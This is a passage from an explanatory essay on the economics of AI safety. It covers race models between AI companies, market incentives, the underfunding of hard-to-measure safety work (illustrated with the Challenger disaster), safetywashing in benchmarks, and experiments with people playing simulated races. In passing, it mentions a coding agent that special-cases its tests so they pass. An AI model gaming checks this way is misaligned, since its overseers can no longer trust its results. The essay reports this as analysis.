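With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is also 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.5 instead, the follower could have won with a safety level of almost 0.3, for a higher payoff than the 0.25 it would get from losing.

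The leader wins in every one of these cases, but the follower reduces safety just by being close. The leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability counts for more in the race, and skimping on safety for less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

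| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because each team then chooses a safety level to suit its average prospects. Weak teams take more risks with safety once they know their own capability, and a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions once teams know everyone's. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on µ.

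Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. With µ = 1, the leader's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Racing for something that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the danger, but for a different reason. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

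They also find that companies expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size, and that in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it could therefore be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives could have selfish reasons to call for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would also relieve the pressure on their own company.

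Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical size. With few companies, extra resources can improve safety because each company has enough for both safety and capabilities. A limit on compute could therefore do harm when there are few companies, although it might help in a crowded market.

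### Gan's estimate of what a common rule would change

Neither of these models estimates how long a race would last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts an estimate by extending Gan's earlier one-company takeoff model to three companies. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5% of total compute, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Finishing early raises a company's chance of winning, from a third to 55% if it finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals.

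In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a rule that sets the same research share for each company, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The difference can be seen in a company's decision whether to finish one month later. Let V be the amount by which total hazard would fall if all three companies took the extra month. If only one takes it, total hazard falls by V/3. The delay lowers that company's expected payoff by 0.25% because money is worth less later, and by another 2.5% because the company is less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, so V must be above about 8.3%. A rule that delays all three companies equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged and lowers total hazard by V, so the extra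 month is worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25%.

These thresholds differ for two reasons. Companies compete for the prize, and each ignores the damage its speed may do to its rivals, which is an externality. Gan removes each factor in turn.

| What the companies face | V needed to accept another month | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
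| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the damage behaves as if every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, were three times as large. Neither order is the right one. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders, but this average drops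 to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The 18-month figure is again the AI Futures Project's assumption. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and chose how strongly the prize rewards an early finish to produce that split. The results are quite sensitive to that choice. If a head start counts for half as much, the companies put only 8% of their compute into capability research, takeoff lasts 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they put in 95% and the risk is 81%. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no level of reward for finishing early leads the companies to put half their compute into capability research.

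The 69-month figure is also hard to take literally. A research share of 0.06% is nearly a halt. It looks attractive partly because the model leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff, so the companies lose almost nothing by waiting. If the common rule may delay takeoff by at most 12 months, it can at best lower the risk from 75% to 47%. This is probably the more useful comparison, and the effect is still large.

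### Why a larger safety budget may not be enough

An alternative to slowing every company down is to make each one spend more on safety. Gan raises the safety share of total compute from 5% to 25% at all three companies and lets them keep racing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. Most of that further drop comes from the slower pace, since the common rule gives about 6% even with the original 5% safety share.

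Some of the benefit disappears because safety research makes speed less dangerous, which gives each company less reason to hold back. Capability research therefore rises from 50% to 75% of compute. If it had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46% by Gan's equations. But spending 75% of compute on capabilities and 25% on safety leaves none for customers, which no real company would accept. The model allows this only because it ignores what customers pay, so it probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. Even without that assumption, a mandatory safety budget doesn't remove the reward for arriving first. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

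One company acting alone reduces the risk by less than its share of the industry would suggest. If one of the three cuts capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals slow down in response to a credible commitment and all the companies can end up better off. The rivals in Gan's example also slow down, but not by much. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

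Gan's oddest result is that companies would slow down if they all open-sourced their capability findings immediately. They would advance together, so none could get ahead, and each company's research would raise the danger at every company in the same proportion as it brought everyone's arrival forward. They would therefore choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Companies underinvest in knowledge they can't keep to themselves (the public-good problem), which helps here because the knowledge is dangerous. The arrangement would work only if publication were complete and instant, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

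### Companies that watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, each company makes one fixed choice, but real companies can see a rival slow down and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge and institutions improve at a steady rate that the companies don't control. Both companies face a risk of losing all future profits, but only if the more advanced one goes beyond what safety work can handle.

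To illustrate the result, suppose that developing at full speed makes a company's own profits grow by 40% a year and its rival's shrink by 20%, and that safety improves half as fast as capabilities can. If both companies slow to the safe speed, each loses 20 percentage points of growth from its own progress but regains 10 because its rival has slowed, for a net loss of 10. If only one slows, it loses the full 20. Assume also that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is beyond the safe level.

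- If the hazard is below 10% a year, the companies race, because even a joint slowdown would cost them more than it saves.
- If it is between 10% and 20%, each company will slow down if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. Both would be better off going slowly.
- Above 20%, racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down even while its rival races.

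In the middle range, the companies need assurance more than punishment. In the usual picture of a race to the bottom, by contrast, "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate", according to an earlier paper quoted by Felstead. In Gan's model, too, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace fails because each company would gain by breaking it.

Safety research can change which range the companies are in. If safety improved at 80% of full speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall to 4% and 8%. With a hazard of 9% a year, companies would then slow down, whereas at half speed they would race. So outside funding for safety research could change how companies behave as well as how safe their systems are. But if the hazard starts from zero and grows with distance from the safe level, racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast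 as capabilities can.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. At the speeds in the example, a company could secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes such a lead worth more than continued restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their unreleased models.

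Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can reward a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, but only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to an industry that releases new AI models every few months, though Armstrong's may fit the end of a race, when a company has no time left to respond.

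Companies need some trust in each other even when they can see whether their rivals are holding back. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another paper by the same two economists, opens with this exchange. In its model, a company that stops can't start again, and the danger comes only from advancing, so stopping ends the danger. Each company also suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops.

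If that suspicion is strong, both companies are certain to race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end. In this moderate case, faster detection can make outcomes worse before it makes them better, because a company that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

### The case that business incentives are enough

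Safety can also bring a company business, but the discussion so far has counted only its costs. A company loses customers when its chatbot gives false advice or its coding agent breaks payroll software. If buyers care about reliability, competition should push companies to provide it. Felstead, who worries about a race to the bottom, also allows that there "may be some profit motive to develop safe AI".

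*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this argument to a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes misbehaves, for instance by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the resulting damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can buy more safety training, with diminishing returns.

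Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others, and part of its gain is therefore their loss. Under Tsoy's formulas, a given fall in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the whole industry when there are five agencies and their services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1).

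However, fiercer competition also cuts each agency's sales and profits, and an agency with fewer sales has less to gain from a safer model. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers that gain by about a third. Total safety training can therefore fall as competition increases, even though each agency still spends more than the industry would choose.

The provider's safety training helps every agency at once, which makes it a public good within the supply chain. The provider doesn't pay for accidents itself and benefits only by charging higher fees, which it negotiates with each agency separately. If it captures half the gain from its work, it will count only half the benefit when deciding how much to do. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but one-to-one bargaining gives them no way to do so. Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest. This matters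 more than the favourable finding about agencies if only the provider can fix the most serious faults.

### Why the models disagree

In both Tsoy's and Gan's models, the profit from taking business from rivals drives investment. Companies in Gan's model overinvest in speed because customers go to whoever arrives first, while agencies in Tsoy's model overinvest in safety because having fewer accidents wins them business. Tsoy and Gan disagree mostly about what wins customers, and the answer probably depends on the kind of fault.

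Tsoy's assumptions are reasonable for ordinary faults. Accidents happen often enough for a business to notice them, and the business that caused them pays and survives to improve. In this model, safety training also costs money but doesn't delay products. These assumptions fit cheap alignment methods that improve a product anyway, such as training on human ratings.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, and its conditions don't hold for catastrophes. Customers can't avoid a supplier because of a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and after a large enough one there may be no market in which to punish it. A company's losses are also limited to what it owns, however much harm it does to others. The argument from business incentives is therefore good for faults that customers see but weak for rare ones they don't. It might still apply to some of the rare faults if the same work fixes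 both kinds, or if small accidents give warning of large ones. None of these models includes either possibility.

### What such models can establish

The race models show that the argument for underinvestment is coherent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster even though it is neither reckless nor badly informed and has as much to lose as anybody. Gan's calculations also compare the sizes of different effects. If the inputs were right, a common limit on capability research would have a much larger effect than a mandatory safety share.

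Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies or how much a month's head start is worth, and the results depend heavily on both. Gan assumed a race and chose the strength of the contest to produce it, so the race isn't evidence that the contest is that strong. Observing real companies race wouldn't settle much either, because in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, companies may race or hold back at the same level of danger, depending on what they expect of each other. It would be more telling if a company shortened its safety tests when a rival drew close and lengthened them again when the rival fell behind.

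All these models also treat a company as a single decision-maker that can compare safety with speed on one scale. In a real company, different people argue for safety and for speed, and the benefits of safety work are usually harder to measure than those of moving faster.

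## Why hard-to-measure safety work loses out inside an organisation

Even a company without rivals could neglect safety research, because its managers have to divide staff and compute among projects, and some results are much easier to see than others. If a team raises a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, everyone knows within days. Preventing an accident is harder to notice because the accident never happens.

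### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a job. Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up on creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered, and preferred a fixed salary. One South Carolina teacher went further and gave students the answers, much like a coding agent that special-cases its tests.

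In the model, the employer can't see effort directly. It sees a signal, x, which is the effort that went into the measured task plus some noise, and it pays a wage

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. If the job has only one task, the main argument against a high α is that it makes the worker's income depend on luck. With two tasks, a high α also draws effort away from the one that x doesn't reflect.

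Suppose the employer can't measure the second task at all, the job is worthless without it, and an hour on either task is equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero, even if workers don't mind risk. With any bonus, however small, workers put every hour into the measured task. On a fixed salary they still do some work, because the model assumes they enjoy working up to a point. They also have no reason to prefer either task, so they divide their time as the employer asks.

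A less extreme example shows how the size of the bonus matters. A team has ten weeks before a release, and spends b of them on raising a benchmark score and s on investigating a suspected fault. The work is worth √b + 2√s million dollars to the company, so each extra week on either task adds less than the one before. The best division for the company is two weeks on the benchmark and eight on the investigation. But the company pays a bonus only for the benchmark. The team also cares somewhat about the fault, so it maximises a√b + k√s, where a is the strength of the bonus and k is how much the team cares about the fault. It therefore chooses b/s = (a/k)².

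| Bonus compared with the team's own concern | Weeks on benchmark | Weeks on investigation | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 2 | 8 | $7.1 million |
| Equally strong | 5 | 5 | $6.7 million |
| Three times as strong | 9 | 1 | $5.0 million |
| Bonus only, no concern | 10 | 0 | $3.2 million |

The strong bonus might also make the team work harder. If the team did twelve weeks' work in the ten weeks, still split nine to one, the result would be worth $5.5 million, which is less than the company would get from a weaker bonus and ordinary hours.

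Rewarding measured work draws effort away from hard-to-measure safety work only if the two compete for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive, because the unmeasured one benefits too. Some alignment work probably fits this case, such as investigating a coding agent's failures when those failures also lower its scores.

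When the tasks do compete, an employer can weaken the bonus, or it can split the job so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest on a salary. A company that sets up a separate safety team is splitting the job. But somebody still has to divide staff and compute between the teams, and if that person's promotion depends on product results, they have the same incentive to favour measurable work.

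In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows what both tasks are worth and sets pay accordingly, so the model doesn't predict that companies will neglect safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many people work for fixed wages. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue but managers of company-owned restaurants usually got no explicit bonus. Safety work loses out only if the employer misjudges its value or the rewards come from people the employer doesn't control. For example, investors can still ask about benchmark scores after an AI company stops paying bonuses for them.

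### Twenty-four successful flights

An employer is especially likely to misjudge work that prevents rare disasters, because a long run without one looks much the same whether the work was good or the organisation was lucky. The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, with seven people aboard. It was the 25th shuttle launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, so it followed 24 successful ones.

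In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

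The 24 successes were weak evidence about which estimate was right. A run of 24 had about a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) on the engineers' estimate and a 99.98% chance on management's. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in management's. It would have taken about 300 successful flights in a row to make the engineers' figure look implausible, because a run that long had less than a 5% chance if they were right. One failure, by contrast, was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on management's.

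NASA could also judge the risk from earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Allowing for early design errors, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300.

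The best evidence was physical damage. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several earlier flights the gas had eroded them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Since a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

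NASA treated each flight that survived such damage as a reason to accept it on the next one. Feynman saw standards for the engines slip in the same way. Aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely, so by its definition no engine had failed.

Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that the joints were dangerous. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that they warned Marshall officials the night before the launch that cold could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster, and that Thiokol executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), but its management reversed this advice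 even though its engineers still opposed the launch.

The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch Challenger didn't know about the written advice against launching, the engineers' opposition or the recent trouble with the O-rings. The Commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known. It also found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before, and that the team in charge of the countdown didn't include one.

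The decision to launch Challenger didn't involve AI, but it was otherwise an outer-loop failure in the strict sense. NASA could have waited for warmer weather, and a dated record shows that people recommended this. Waiting wouldn't have repaired the joint, but it would have avoided the conditions that the engineers warned about. The Rogers Commission put most of the blame on communication and management at Marshall. Poor communication explains why senior officials launched, but not why the managers who did hear the warning rejected it. Those managers had seen damaged seals hold before, and by then, in the Commission's words, NASA and Thiokol were treating the joint as "an acceptable flight risk".

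### The outermost feedback loop

The reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay about the "outermost feedback loop" gives a general reason to expect this imbalance in AI. Developers can check capability research against revenue, but they can check alignment research only against fallible judgement. Managers may back the wrong capability projects for a while, but eventually customers won't pay for a product that doesn't work. The commenter added that a developer can always recover from a failure in capability research and try again, but may not be able to recover from a failure in alignment.

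The commenter argued that if capability research is easier to automate for these reasons, the developers who worry least about the risk will push ahead fastest, and only laws or social pressure could hold them back. Carlsmith agreed that this was quite possible. The same asymmetry also affects ordinary budget meetings, where the safety team has to ask for trust because it has no equivalent of the capability team's sales figures.

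The size of the asymmetry depends on the kind of safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Another commenter described a problem that affects both kinds. People can usually check whether a gap that an AI reviewer finds in an analysis is real, but if the reviewer finds none, they can't easily check that nothing is missing. A manager who receives a safety report that lists no problems has the same difficulty.

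Some alignment failures do reduce revenue. A company whose coding agent breaks payroll software will lose customers, as it would in Tsoy's model of business incentives. The outermost loop is weak mainly for faults that are rare, delayed or invisible to the buyer, including those that could cause a catastrophe.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The obvious remedy is to give safety its own metrics. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing safety benchmarks measured anything apart from capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's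 capability score.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relation, and −100% means the order is reversed. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

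| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Being confident only when correct | 20% |
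| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They suggest that companies do this for public relations and researchers do it to win grants, but they didn't measure how often either happens.

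How a metric is calculated can matter more than what it is meant to measure. Calibration error and the Brier score both assess how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy itself. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20% for calibration error.

The figure of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use them in experiments on supervising AI. Many people would call both capability tests, just as they might disagree about whether to classify a given block of compute as safety or capability. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't rule out that a particular technique could make one model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation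 doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

They recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is sensible advice for dividing a limited budget, as long as the properties that improve with scale continue to do so. A property that improved with scale among the chat models of 2024 might stop improving, or might still not be good enough when a company wants to release a new model.

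Later studies found that safety benchmarks also often disagree with each other. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found that, except for three jailbreak tests, many of the benchmarks that were distinct from capability correlated very little with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than among themselves. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

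Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were an exception because they did measure something distinct, but models that did well on them tended to do badly on tests of whether they would answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in an analysis of eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. A single safety score explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three separate scores, for strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of harmful contexts, explained 77%.

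The choice of benchmark can therefore decide which model looks safest. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, in which a model judges records of what other agents did, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. R-Judge's headline metric hides this kind of failure. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested on it.

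Wang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about all such correlations. They saw what looked like a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they used 18 (+0.02).

### How a measure can protect a budget

Unmeasured safety work is easy to cut, so these results are not enough reason to leave it unmeasured and trust the people who do it. Suppose a company's safety team keeps the chance of a serious accident at 1% per release, and a manager saves money by cutting the team, which raises the chance to 2%. The savings appear in the next accounts. The chance of 24 releases without an accident falls only from 79% to 62%, so the manager will probably never see any sign of the mistake. A good measure of the model's faults would reveal the increased risk before an accident did.

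A measure also lets the company reward safety work directly. In the ten-week example, the strong benchmark bonus left one week for the investigation. If the company kept that bonus and added one for confirmed findings that was five times as strong as the team's own concern, the team would go back to two weeks on the benchmark and eight on the investigation. If the second bonus instead rewarded raising the model's refusal score, the team might spend those eight weeks teaching the model to refuse more requests, and the fault would remain. The multitask problem would then arise within safety research, with easily measured safety work crowding out the rest.

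Desai and colleagues want to improve safety evaluation, but they acknowledge that people could use findings like theirs to argue against it. Ren and colleagues also want better benchmarks, and they ask designers to report how closely the scores follow capability. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. For several benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered a model's full score from about ten well-chosen questions, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

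Even an accurate measure protects safety work only if people agree in advance on what result would make them stop. NASA had measured how deeply hot gas eroded the space shuttle's O-rings, and officials used the measurement to argue that the shuttle was safe to fly.

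## Experiments with people in simulated AI races

Race models make assumptions about how people respond to a rival's progress and to shared danger. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying volunteers to play a simplified race. In a controlled experiment, they change one rule for some of the players and compare the results. In a role-playing game, people act as governments or companies in a more detailed scenario, but everyone plays under much the same rules, so it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

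### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online, each playing a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so an average race lasted nine rounds.

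The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. But winners, unlike losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything.

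These rules give the following average earnings, in points, for a nine-round race:

| How the player and the rival behave | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a 10% maximum, the players hardly face a dilemma, since two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. With the higher maximums, both players do much better if both stay Safe, but each is tempted to make a single Unsafe move, which wins the race by half a step at little risk.

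Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose it 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played, but found no significant relationship. The first result is surprising because a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 34% chance of a setback in the 60% version and 51% in the 90% version.

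They added the 10% version after seeing these results, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two versions is weak evidence that the level of risk mattered. It was just significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049), but not in regressions that accounted for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. The versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

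### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. They hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so the results are better suited to suggesting explanations than to confirming them.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (a coefficient of 0.64). That would raise an even chance to about 65%. However, in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times higher (a coefficient of 0.28), and the effect just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs that often chose Unsafe throughout the game, rather than from players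 responding to the last move.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move of the game (p = 0.11). When players had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

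The rules also gave a losing player a reason to choose Unsafe other than catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect an extra 1.4 points a round without risk.

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population of players who each follow one of four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, copying the rival's last move after starting Safe, or copying it after starting Unsafe. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. If they switch readily, "always Unsafe" takes over when the maximum is 10%, copying from an Unsafe start when it is 60%, and copying from a Safe start when it is 90%. "Always Safe" never lasts, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move.

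In this form, the model predicts that unsafe play almost disappears with a 90% maximum, but this did not happen with real players. The model fits their behaviour better if earnings only weakly influence which strategy people adopt. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit adds little independent support.

### Competition that never varied

Every player in this experiment raced a rival for the same prize. Without a comparison group that played alone or shared the prize equally, the results can't establish that competition causes unsafe choices. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, because it paid more in every round.

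Fernández Domingos and Han review other experiments that did vary the contest. People often took more risk when the winner received more of the prize or when they were unlikely to win, although the effect depended on the details. Few of these experiments involved a repeated race in which risky moves both brought a player closer to winning and increased the danger.

The other important limit is that the experiment left out the externality in Gan's race model. The danger fell only on the player who had taken the risk, and even that player could escape it by losing. We therefore can't tell from the results whether people neglect harm to others.

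Patent-race experiments also test how people respond to falling behind, but players choose only how much to invest in getting ahead, not how safely to do it. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a theory of how investment should change with the gap between competitors, and found that investment mostly didn't change as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, at least when the followers weren't far behind. In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players made the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind. These experiments don't settle whether a company that falls behind is more likely to take more risks or give up.

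### Paying for protection that covers everyone

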